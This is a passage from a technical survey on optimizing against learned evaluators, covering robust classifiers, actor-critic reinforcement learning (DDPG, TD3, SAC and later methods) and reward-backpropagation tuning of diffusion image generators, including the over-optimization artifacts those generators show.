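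*Adversarial training* makes a classifier learn from the worst nearby version of each image. It chooses the weights that minimize

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)]

where y is now the correct label. For a linear classifier with a cap on each pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues show, the inner maximum subtracts ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) from the score of the correct class. In the running example every image starts 5.9 points down. A weight now has to earn more than it costs, so roughly speaking a pixel keeps its weight only if its average brightness differs between the classes by more than 2ε. The classifier loses its many faint cues and keeps the ones large enough to see. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that their adversarially trained network had more localized and interpretable weights.

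Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such gradients to generate images. They adversarially trained a standard network on ImageNet, with no generator or discriminator. To generate an image of a given class, they sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to that class and took 60 gradient steps on the pixels to raise the class score. This produced varied, recognizable pictures. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into realistic animals. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that the same gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier yields only imperceptible and meaningless changes.

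Gradient ascent on a network's score is therefore not harmful in itself. The procedure is the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because training gave the classifiers different gradients. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since the robust network used to generate these pictures classified only 45% of ImageNet images correctly.

Santurkar and colleagues evaluated their images with the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. They scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, the best image generator of the time. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which carry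 over to the classifier behind the Inception Score and inflate its confidence.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful. Real images lie on a thin surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all possible pixel values. At any image, the gradient of a score has one part along the surface, which leads to other plausible images, and another off it, which leads to static. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the score's sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise. A classifier that ignores off-surface noise must therefore have gradients that point towards plausible images.

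Robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that this penalty acts together with the ordinary training loss, which uses only real images. The score has to vary along the surface to distinguish classes, whereas varying off the surface does not reduce the ordinary loss, so the penalty can flatten the off-surface directions more easily. In experiments, they found the predicted pattern after adversarial training and after two methods based on penalizing steep gradients and smoothing with noise.

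The linear account is incomplete. Srinivas and colleagues note that averaging a classifier's gradient over noisy copies of an image tends to make the gradient look sharper to people, which could not happen if the score were exactly linear. A classifier may not need to be fully robust to have meaningful gradients. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) recounts an earlier experiment in which training against a weak attacker gave little or no protection from attacks but still produced gradients that looked meaningful.

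Even a meaningful gradient can follow the wrong features. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradients of an ideal classifier follow only the parts of an image that carry information about its label, which in a biased dataset can include the background. Santurkar and colleagues saw this problem in one version of a robust classifier they trained to tell horses from zebras. It appeared to have learned to associate horses with blue sky, and using gradient ascent to raise its "horse" score failed to turn zebras into convincing horses.

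## Robots and simulated bodies: DDPG, TD3 and SAC

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train robot controllers by following a critic's gradient. Unlike a frozen classifier, which never learns from the images it misclassifies, the critic can learn from actions it wrongly rates highly, because the robot carries them out and the resulting rewards go into the critic's training data. But the critic also supplies part of its own training targets, so its errors can compound.

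In a game with a few buttons, an algorithm can compute the critic's score for each button and pick the highest. This becomes impractical for a robot. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out that an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even if each joint has only three torque settings. An algorithm can avoid searching through them by using the critic's gradient to adjust the action slightly toward a higher score.

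### The deterministic policy gradient

Researchers used to believe that a deterministic policy had no policy gradient, or that computing one required a model of the environment. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved otherwise. Write μ(s) for the action the actor picks in state s. Their theorem states that

∇J = E[(∂μ(s)/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂Q(s,a)/∂a], with a = μ(s)

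∂Q/∂a is the action gradient, evaluated at the action the actor would take. The actor's Jacobian, ∂μ/∂θ, converts this gradient into a change in the weights. The average E is over the states the policy visits, with later states discounted. In this formula, Q is the true expected return under the current policy.

The proof shows that the formula needs no term for how changing the policy changes the states it visits, roughly because Q already counts everything that follows from an action, including the states it leads to. Since the formula averages over states but not over actions, it can need far fewer samples when there are many joints.

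Practical algorithms depart from the theorem in two ways. They train on states gathered by earlier, noisier versions of the policy and drop the extra term this adds to the gradient. They also replace the true Q with a learned critic. Silver and colleagues warn that the resulting update may not point in a direction that increases expected return. They prove that a critic gives the right gradient under two conditions. Its slope with respect to the action, taken at the actor's action, must be linear in the critic's weights, with the actor's Jacobian as the features, and those weights must minimize the squared error in the slope. Deep networks violate the first condition, and the second requires the true slopes, which no one observes.

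### One DDPG update

Lillicrap and colleagues made the method work with deep networks. At each time step the robot takes the action μ(s) plus some random noise, and the algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer* that holds the last million such transitions. It then performs one update:

1. It draws 64 transitions at random from the buffer.
2. It fits the critic. The target for each transition is y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor, called *target networks*. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a predicted value of 50 for the next state, the target is 50.5. The critic's weights then change so that Q(s,a) moves towards y.
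3. It computes the action that the actor would take now in each sampled state, and differentiates Q with respect to the action at that point. The stored action plays no part in this step.
4. It multiplies each action gradient by the actor's Jacobian, averages over the 64 states, and moves the actor's weights in that direction.
5. It moves each target network 0.1% of the way towards the current network. At that rate, a change takes about 700 updates to get halfway into the copy.

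The critic learns from recorded actions, but the algorithm uses it to compute the targets in step 2 and the slopes in step 3 at the actor's current actions, which the robot may never have taken.

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Lillicrap and colleagues scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics gets 1. DDPG averaged 0.90 on a running "cheetah" and 0.68 on a one-legged hopper. Without target networks, it averaged −0.01 and 0.08. Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the trained critics' estimates with the returns the robots then received. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. They were less accurate on harder tasks, but DDPG could still learn good policies there.

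### How overestimates grow

An algorithm that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. DDPG trains its policy by gradient ascent on the critic and never takes an explicit maximum, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that gradient ascent also leads to overestimation.

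Their argument compares two small updates of equal size from the same starting actor. One follows the learned critic's slope, and the other follows the slope of the true value. The update along the critic's slope must raise the critic's estimate at least as much as the other does, and the update along the true slope must raise the true value at least as much. Suppose the critic does not, on average, underestimate the actor that followed the true slope. Then

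estimate for the critic's update ≥ estimate for the true update ≥ true value of the true update ≥ true value of the critic's update

so the critic overestimates the actor that training actually produces. The evaluator with a ripple, described earlier, gives a small example. It was too low by 0.03 at the action where the deterministic actor started and too high by 0.09 where the actor stopped.

A single overestimate of this size would matter little, but the critic's next targets use the actor's new actions, so bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate equals the expected return plus the discounted sum of the errors its updates leave at each step of the trajectory. With γ = 0.99, a steady error of 0.1 per step makes the estimate 10 too high. The actor then moves towards the actions whose values are most inflated, and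 the cycle repeats.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods", the paper that introduced TD3, tests whether DDPG's critic overestimates values in practice. It trains DDPG for a million steps on two simulated bodies, Hopper and Walker2d. During training, it compares the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that follow the current policy from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimates on both tasks.

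Another of their experiments separates the critic's own errors from the actor's effect on them. They trained critics on Hopper with target networks that moved at different speeds, including a version with no delay. With a fixed policy, every version converged to similar values, although the one with no delay was more volatile. When the policy also learned from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The divergence in this experiment therefore required both bootstrapping and an actor that kept moving to wherever the critic's estimates were highest. The experiment did not include an actor trained with score-function gradients on the same critic, which might well have diverged too.

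### What TD3 changes

Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), modifies DDPG in three places. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

The actor still follows the gradient of Q₁ alone, so errors in that gradient can still push the actor toward worse actions. But an overestimate by Q₁ now enters the targets only if the second critic also overestimates. This may happen because both critics train on the same buffer and targets.

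Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates introduces underestimation. If the critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the actor moves away from underrated actions, so underestimates do not spread through the targets the way overestimates do. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several later studies that measured the underestimation.

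TD3 also adds noise to the action a′ in the target. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is clipped to ±0.5, while torques typically range from −1 to 1. The critic therefore learns a value averaged over nearby actions, which flattens narrow peaks that a deterministic actor could otherwise climb. A noisy actor provides similar smoothing, but TD3 applies it through the critic's targets. The actor's update still uses the slope at a single noiseless action.

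Finally, TD3 updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its error before the actor changes again.

The table below gives the average return for each ablation over the last ten evaluations, across ten runs of a million steps each. Fujimoto and colleagues also retuned DDPG's network sizes, learning rates and exploration, so the table shows the effect of this retuning separately from the effects of TD3's three changes.

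| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, standard implementation | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG, retuned | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned, plus lower of two critics | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| TD3 (all three changes) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the lower of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without noise on target actions | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
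| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |

The second critic matters more than the noise or the delay. Removing it lowers TD3's return by 80% on Ant, a four-legged body, and by over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, removing it does not lower the return, and most of the improvement over standard DDPG comes from retuning. Removing the noise or the delay lowers the return by over a quarter on Hopper and by much less elsewhere. The harm from overestimation therefore seems to vary widely between tasks, from little to serious.

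The same experiments allow a rough comparison with PPO, which does not differentiate its critic. Measured by peak average return, the retuned DDPG was behind PPO on Hopper (1,860 against 2,165), Walker2d (3,098 against 3,318) and Ant (889 against 1,083), but far ahead on HalfCheetah. TD3 was well ahead of PPO on all four. DDPG and TD3 also reuse old data much more than PPO does, so the gradient is not the only difference. TD3 and the retuned DDPG both differentiate the critic, but on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant this approach beat PPO only with TD3's fixes for the critic's errors.

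### What SAC changes

Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a noisy actor and rewards it for staying noisy. In the usual design, the actor outputs a mean m(s) and a spread σ(s) for each torque, and the action is

a = tanh(m(s) + σ(s)z)

where z is a standard normal draw and tanh keeps the torque between −1 and 1. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, give the actor's objective, which is to maximize

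E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

The second term is an *entropy bonus*, which is larger when the policy is more spread out and is weighted by α. The critic's target includes the same bonus, along with the lower of two critics' estimates. SAC trains the actor on the pathwise gradient of both terms.

As the ripple example showed, an actor that can adjust its own noise tends to reduce it, and is then exposed again to the critic's narrow errors. The entropy bonus counteracts this by rewarding noise. In that example, an actor centred on the best action loses σ² of reward on average from its noise, and the bonus adds α log σ. Reward plus bonus is highest at σ = √(α/2), so α = 0.02 would keep the noise at 0.1, enough to average out the ripple.

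Nauman and Cygan also offer a way to understand the lower of two critics. It equals the average of the two estimates minus half the gap between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

TD3 and SAC penalize actions on which their critics disagree. Nauman and Cygan show that this makes them act roughly like a risk-averse agent, which accepts a lower expected return for more certainty. The penalty accumulates over later steps, as overestimates do, so the resulting policy generally doesn't have the highest expected return unless the critics agree everywhere.

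### Fresh data and fixed data

If the critic overrates a torque, the actor moves towards it and the robot starts to apply roughly that torque, with exploration noise added. The actual reward and next state go into the buffer, and later updates lower the critic's estimate. Because the actor moves towards overrated actions, the robot collects data where the critic most needs correcting.

New data corrects the critic's overestimates slowly. With a full buffer of a million transitions and 64 draws per update, each new transition is drawn about once in 15,600 updates, although the robot will usually add many similar ones before then. The new target also contains only one real reward, and the critic's own estimate supplies the rest. If the critic overrates the next state too, that state's value has to come down first. Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimates in robots that collected fresh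 data throughout, so such data limits the error but doesn't eliminate it.

New data does less to correct the critic's underestimates, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so the robot rarely tries them. Nauman and Cygan's algorithm trains two actors to address this. A pessimistic actor is used to compute the critic's targets and serves as the final policy, while an optimistic actor chooses the robot's actions during training. The optimistic actor's objective adds a bonus for disagreement between the critics, which TD3 and SAC penalize, and a separate penalty keeps this actor close to the pessimistic one. Across 30 simulated tasks with ten runs each, the algorithm learned faster and performed better at the end of training than the baselines tested.

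This correction does not happen in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an actor learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of a robot's past behaviour. A small example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a machine has a single state and chooses a torque a between 0 and 3. The true reward is 2a − a², so the best torque is 1. The log contains torques spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic is a straight line fitted by least squares.

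The line predicts every reward in the log to within 0.17. But it rises by 1 for each unit of torque, so the actor increases the torque to 3, where the critic predicts a reward of about 3.2 and the true reward is −3. Bootstrapping then multiplies the error. With γ = 0.9, the critic's estimate of the policy's value settles at about 32, while the true value is −30 and the best possible policy is worth 10. The overestimate also spreads to the torques in the log, because every target includes the inflated estimate of later rewards. The critic estimates that applying no torque once and then following the policy is worth about 29, but the true value is −27.

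More training on the same log changes nothing, because no record in it contradicts the line. A machine that could try a torque of 3 would receive a reward of −3 on its first attempt. Once such attempts make up about 1% of the data, the best-fitting line slopes downwards and the actor reduces the torque. A neural network is much more flexible than a straight line, but no record constrains its predictions outside the data either.

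This failure comes from training on the critic's estimates for actions that no one has tried, not from the pathwise gradient. The critic's line has the same slope everywhere, so a score-function gradient that used this critic to score new torques would also drive the actor to 3. An actor trained only on the log's recorded rewards would not receive the false score. Offline training that relies on the critic's estimates for untried actions therefore needs a constraint that keeps the actor near the recorded ones. A frozen reward model raises the same problem, although its errors do not compound through bootstrapping.

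### Accurate values, wrong slopes

A critic's slope can be wrong even where its values are exactly right. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, with different slopes at those points. They illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) and a degree-10 polynomial. If the polynomial matches the function at eleven evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, its slope at x = 0.8, one of those points, is about +9.5, while the true slope is −0.14. If the polynomial were the critic and the function the true value, an actor at that point would move the wrong way even though the critic had no error on its data.

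One remedy is to train the critic to match slopes as well as values. Saglam and Kalogerias instead avoid the critic's derivative altogether. Their algorithm, off-policy compatible policy gradient (oCPG), perturbs the actor's action by σz, where z is a vector of standard normal draws, and uses the difference between two of the critic's values:

estimated action gradient = z · [Q(s, a + σz) − Q(s, a)] / σ

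If the difference is positive, the actor moves towards the perturbed action, and if it is negative, away from it. The usual chain rule then carries the result into the actor's weights. They prove that the error in the resulting gradient is at most proportional to

√p · (ε/σ + Gσ)

where p is the number of action dimensions, ε is the critic's typical error in value at the perturbed actions, and G bounds how quickly the true slope changes. A small σ magnifies errors in value, and a large one blurs the true slope. The critic's own slope does not appear in the bound, so fitting values well is enough.

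They built oCPG on TD3, with σ = 0.1, and compared final returns over ten runs on six tasks.

| Task | TD3 | SAC | oCPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,225 | 3,946 | 5,285 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,745 | 6,074 | 7,957 |
| Hopper | 3,620 | 3,585 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,290 | 5,568 | 5,348 |
| Swimmer | 60 | 58 | 123 |
| Walker2d | 4,842 | 4,725 | 4,954 |

In Saglam and Kalogerias's statistical tests, oCPG was the best of the three on three tasks and level with the others on the rest. They attribute the improvement over TD3 to the gradient, which they describe as the only difference between the two algorithms. But their listed settings give oCPG's actor a learning rate of 0.00005 and TD3's 0.0003. The sixfold lower rate gives the critic more time to keep up with the actor, so it may explain some of the gain.

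The two-point formula is the score-function gradient for a Gaussian policy with mean a and standard deviation σ, where the critic scores the sampled actions and Q(s, a) is the baseline. On average, it gives the same smoothed slope of the critic as a pathwise gradient at noisy actions. TD3's actor uses the unsmoothed slope, so the experiment may show that smoothing the critic helps, rather than that differentiating it hurts. In early trials, values of σ below 0.1 gave worse results, which fits this reading because the formula approaches the unsmoothed slope as σ shrinks.

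### Pathwise training on current data

DDPG, TD3 and SAC rely on large replay buffers of old experience. More recent work has trained actors by pathwise gradients using only data from the current policy. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) describes an extreme case, an algorithm called action value gradient (AVG) that learns from each transition once and then discards it. SAC, TD3 and PPO failed on four simulated tasks when their buffers held only one transition. AVG learned effectively without target networks or a second critic, using an entropy bonus and careful scaling of its inputs and errors. It also trained a physical robot arm and a mobile robot.

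*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2026) presents REPPO, which applies the idea to large batches from many parallel simulations, where PPO is a standard choice. REPPO first collects a batch with the current policy and computes the critic's targets once. Each target blends estimates that use one real reward, two real rewards and so on, with the critic predicting the rest. The actor then follows the critic's slope at freshly sampled actions, with an entropy bonus. If the actor's KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch exceeds a limit, the update moves the actor back toward that policy instead of following the critic.

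Voelcker and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why a good critic is needed. They trained Gaussian policies on a known function, using score-function gradients, pathwise gradients of the function itself, and pathwise gradients of an accurate and an inaccurate learned approximation. All three pathwise versions took much steadier steps than the score-function version, but steady steps are not necessarily correct. The researchers conclude that pathwise methods need either the true gradient or a strong approximation to it.

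Voelcker and colleagues give several reasons why REPPO's critic is good enough. The critic is reliable only for actions like those in the latest batch, and the KL limit keeps the actor close to those actions. The targets contain several real rewards and come from the current policy, so REPPO doesn't need target networks or the lower of two critics' estimates. The critic also predicts a distribution over ranges of value, trained with a classification loss, instead of a single number trained with squared error. They call this change crucial. Normalizing the activations inside the network helped on most tasks, but mattered less than it does for algorithms that learn from old data. They judge these choices by how well the policies perform, which is only indirect evidence that the critic's slopes are accurate.

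The REPPO paper compared REPPO with PPO on 23 tasks from one set of simulated control problems and 8 manipulation tasks from another, giving each algorithm 50 million steps and 20 runs. On the 23 tasks, both took roughly 600 to 800 seconds to converge in most cases, and REPPO's normalized returns were about 33% higher. By the end of training, about four in five REPPO runs had reached 90% of the top score and stayed above it, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than PPO's. REPPO also performed about as well as FastTD3, a recent variant of TD3 that stored more than 10 million past transitions. On the 8 manipulation tasks, REPPO's median performance was clearly better than PPO's, but the average was too uncertain to separate them.

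A good part of REPPO's advantage over PPO seems to be available without differentiating the critic. In one ablation, Voelcker and colleagues kept REPPO's critic but replaced the pathwise gradient with a score-function gradient. In another, they used PPO's clipped objective inside REPPO, which did slightly worse than PPO itself. The score-function version did much better than the clipped one. They credit the learned critic and the use of fresh actions, which avoids PPO's need to reweight old ones.

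## Image generators tuned by backpropagation through a reward model

Developers can tune an image generator much as DDPG trains a robot controller, by differentiating an evaluator's score with respect to the output. The evaluator is a reward model trained on people's judgements of pictures, and it usually stays frozen during tuning. The generator is usually a *diffusion model*, which runs one large network dozens of times to produce a picture, so computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through all of those runs.

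### From noise to picture, and back

A diffusion model learns by predicting the random noise that its developers have mixed into real pictures. To produce a new picture in 50 steps, it starts from pure noise, x₅₀, and removes a little at a time until it reaches x₀. At step t, the network takes the current image xₜ and the prompt and outputs an estimate ε of the noise. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the finished picture:

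x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε) / αₜ

The next image combines this guess with slightly less noise than before:

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε

Here αₜ and σₜ are fixed numbers that set the proportions of picture and noise. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the late steps mostly determine the fine detail. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion, where x₀ is a compressed picture that a decoder network expands into pixels.

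The reward model supplies an action gradient with one entry per colour value. Backpropagation carries it through the decoder to give g₀, the slope of the score with respect to x₀. Since each step has the form xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜε, the chain rule takes the slope back one step at a time:

gₜ = aₜgₜ₋₁ + bₜ(∂ε/∂xₜ)ᵀgₜ₋₁

The same weights θ produce ε at every step, so each step adds its own term to the gradient for the weights:

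∇r = b₁(∂ε/∂θ)ᵀg₀ + b₂(∂ε/∂θ)ᵀg₁ + … + b₅₀(∂ε/∂θ)ᵀg₄₉

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that computing all 50 terms for Stable Diffusion takes about 1 terabyte of memory, compared with 20 gigabytes for a single step. They halved the memory needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed, reduced it to 15 gigabytes.

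Neither technique stabilizes the gradient. The gradient term for the first step passes back through 49 later runs of the network, so if each run increased it by 20%, it would grow about 7,600-fold.

### Where each method cuts the gradient

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used LoRA and checkpointing to backpropagate through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a method they call DRaFT. A variant, DRaFT-K, keeps only the gradient terms for the last K steps. They used both methods to train the model on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model fitted to people's choices between generated pictures. The full gradient raised the average score from 0.270 to 0.303. DRaFT-K reached 0.343 with K = 10, 0.350 with K = 5 and 0.347 with K = 1.

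The shortened gradient approximates the full one poorly. Gradients for K above 30 are nearly at right angles to the gradient for K = 1. Clark and colleagues suggest that the shortened version trains better because the full gradient explodes. Shrinking over-long gradients before each update helped the 50-step version considerably, but it still did worse than the shortened version. The same change made almost no difference with K = 1.

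Training on the last step alone still changes the whole image, because sampling uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights only near the end of sampling, the images changed little unless those weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

The best version, DRaFT-LV, reduces the variance of the one-step gradient. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, repeats the last denoising step, scores the result again, and adds up the gradients. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as K = 1 with roughly 10% more computation, and reached a score of 0.354. The paper also reports results for a DDPG-style critic, which predicts the final reward from an intermediate step and so avoids backpropagating through the long chain of denoising steps. The critic outperformed the full gradient but not the shortened ones, and its predictions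 were poor for the early, noisy steps.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) before DRaFT. ReFL stops a 40-step run at a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the final image, x̂₀, directly, and backpropagates the reward gradient through that one step. Xu and colleagues chose the last ten steps because reward scores were low for all predictions during the first 15 steps and did not clearly separate good images from bad until about step 30. They report that training on the final step alone was very unstable, whereas Clark and colleagues found that training on that step alone slightly outperformed ReFL. Clark and colleagues trained only LoRA weights, which may partly explain the difference.

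Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, AlignProp, backpropagates through the last K steps, drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update so that early steps receive some credit. On HPSv2 (multiplied by ten), it scored 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed K of 10 and 2.91 for K = 1. Clark and colleagues instead found that small K was better. Both groups compared versions after equal amounts of training, so the compute each update takes doesn't explain the disagreement.

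*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRTune, which treats the network's input at each step as a constant. This removes the term with ∂ε/∂xₜ from the chain rule above, leaving gₜ = aₜgₜ₋₁. Each step then only multiplies the gradient by a known number, so backpropagation can skip any step that is not being trained. DRTune trains a few evenly spaced steps across the whole run, about a tenth of the total. When the input was not held constant, the gradient grew rapidly once K reached 15.

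Wu and colleagues trained each method for two hours on four GPUs. DRTune scored 40.6 on HPSv2.1, a later version of the same reward model that uses a different scale. The better of two ReFL settings scored 39.4, DRaFT-LV scored 39.0, and AlignProp, whose updates are slow, scored 34.0. The gap was far wider on a reward for left-right symmetry, where DRTune reduced the asymmetry measure to 0.06 and every other method stayed above 0.7. Symmetry depends on layout, so a method that gives early steps little or no gradient has trouble producing it.

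| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All | Finished picture |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Finished picture |
| DRaFT-LV | Last one, repeated with fresh noise | Finished picture and its repeats |
| ReFL | One, at a random late point | Guess made at that step |
| AlignProp | Last K, with K random | Finished picture |
| DRTune | A few, evenly spaced | Guess made at a random later step |

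### What happens when training goes on too long

Clark and colleagues first trained image generators to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates pictures from 1 to 10, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but the generators later collapsed and produced very similar high-scoring pictures.

This collapse can happen even when the evaluator is perfectly accurate. The aesthetic predictor scores one picture at a time and does not take the prompt as input, so a generator maximizes its average score by drawing the single highest-scoring picture every time. HPSv2 does take the prompt as input, so it penalizes drawing the same picture for all prompts, but it does not penalize drawing the same picture each time a given prompt is repeated. SAC's entropy bonus addresses the same problem in robots, but the basic reward objective for images has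 no such term.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the collapse happened even with 95% of it switched off. They then added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could produce overly stylized pictures.

They also compared early stopping, a KL penalty and *LoRA scaling* as ways to keep the generator from fitting one reward model too closely. The KL penalty was a squared difference between the old and new noise estimates, calculated only at the last step. LoRA scaling multiplies the trained correction BA by a number below 1 after training. They trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, a second reward model trained on separate human choices. LoRA scaling worked best. For their largest model, they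 trained on a weighted mix of three reward models and multiplied the correction by 0.75.

In another of their results, tuning on HPSv2 with K = 1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while tuning on PickScore raised it by only 0.018. The gap gives a rough idea of how much improvement is specific to one reward model, though part of it may reflect real differences between the two groups of people whose choices trained the models. Both reward models also started from the same pretrained network, so PickScore may well share some of HPSv2's errors, which this comparison would miss.

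The full gradient caused a much faster collapse in Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments. Within two passes through the training prompts, the generator produced the same picture for every prompt. They introduced AlignProp's random cut to prevent this, but still list over-optimization as a limitation when the reward function is imperfect. Wu and colleagues report that over-optimized pictures can have very high aesthetic scores but poor visual quality. They stopped training early and multiplied the LoRA correction by 0.7.

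### Visible styles and hidden patterns

The damage that researchers describe in tuned generators is nearly all visible, unlike the changes produced by adversarial attacks on classifiers, which people can usually hardly see. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, trace several colour casts to particular reward models, and Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, describe recurring flaws in pictures from generators tuned with ReFL.

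| Artifact | Evaluator | Reported by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter colours, less realism | HPSv2 | Clark and colleagues | Visible, overrated style |
| Reddish tones | HPSv2 | Shen and colleagues | Visible, overrated style |
| Purple images | PickScore | Shen and colleagues | Visible, overrated style |
| Overexposed areas | ImageReward | Shen and colleagues | Visible, overrated style |
| Rich detail when the prompt asks for a simple drawing | Preference reward models | Clark and colleagues | Visible, overrated style |
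| Similar faces, spots of light in the background | HPSv2.1 | Sorokin and colleagues | Visible, overrated style, with lost variety |
| Unnatural grain | Preference reward models | Sorokin and colleagues | Visible texture, closest to an adversarial pattern |
| Cat-like texture on a mouse | Image classifier | Clark and colleagues | Visible feature that misleads the classifier |
| Harsh fine texture, an octopus with extra arms | Formula rewarding pictures that compress badly | Clark and colleagues | Visible, and correctly scored by the formula |

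The closest thing to a direct comparison with adversarial examples is an experiment by Clark and colleagues, who tuned a generator so that a standard ImageNet classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. An attacker who edits pixels could probably get the same labels with changes too faint to see. The tuned generator instead kept each animal's shape and gave it cat-like textures. This fits the earlier contrast between attacking one picture and training a generator, whose changes have no size limit and must work for many prompts.

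Pictures with visible artifacts may also contain hidden patterns. People found these artifacts by eye and would have missed a faint perturbation. Wu and colleagues took one precaution that could help prevent such patterns. Their larger generator produces pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but the reward model takes smaller ones, so they shifted each picture randomly by a few pixels before shrinking it. If shrinking to a width of 224 keeps individual pixels instead of averaging them, the reward model receives only about one pixel in 21. Without the random shift, a generator could raise its score by changing just those pixels.

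### Quality against variety

Sorokin and colleagues measured how much variety an image generator loses when trained with ReFL. They used a separate image-recognition network to measure the average difference between images generated from the same prompt. As training on HPSv2.1 raised the reward, this difference shrank, and the generator began to produce similar faces for different prompts.

Their first remedy needs no further training. The original generator runs the early steps, which settle layout and pose, and the tuned generator runs the rest. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the original for 10 of 40 steps raised the variety measure from 0.172 to 0.220 and lowered the HPSv2.1 score from 37.8 to 36.8. Switching later gives more variety but lower quality, because ReFL's generator makes many of its improvements in the early steps.

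Their second remedy, ImageReFL, trains the generator to improve images in the late denoising steps. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate step, uses the generator to denoise it, and scores the result. An ordinary noise-prediction loss discourages overfitting, and every fourth update is a normal ReFL update from pure noise. The tuned generator then needs to run only the last 10 of 40 steps. Variety is again 0.220, the HPSv2.1 score is 37.0, and two of the three other quality models give slightly higher scores than with plain ReFL. Sorokin and colleagues think this indicates that part of ReFL's lead on HPSv2.1 was overfitting.

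A study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes compared the two methods. ImageReFL won on variety in 69% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the generator and reward model. It also won on attractiveness in three of four settings, but in the fourth it won 46% of comparisons. One drawback is that the user must keep two sets of weights.

### Why a frozen reward model is more exposed than an online critic

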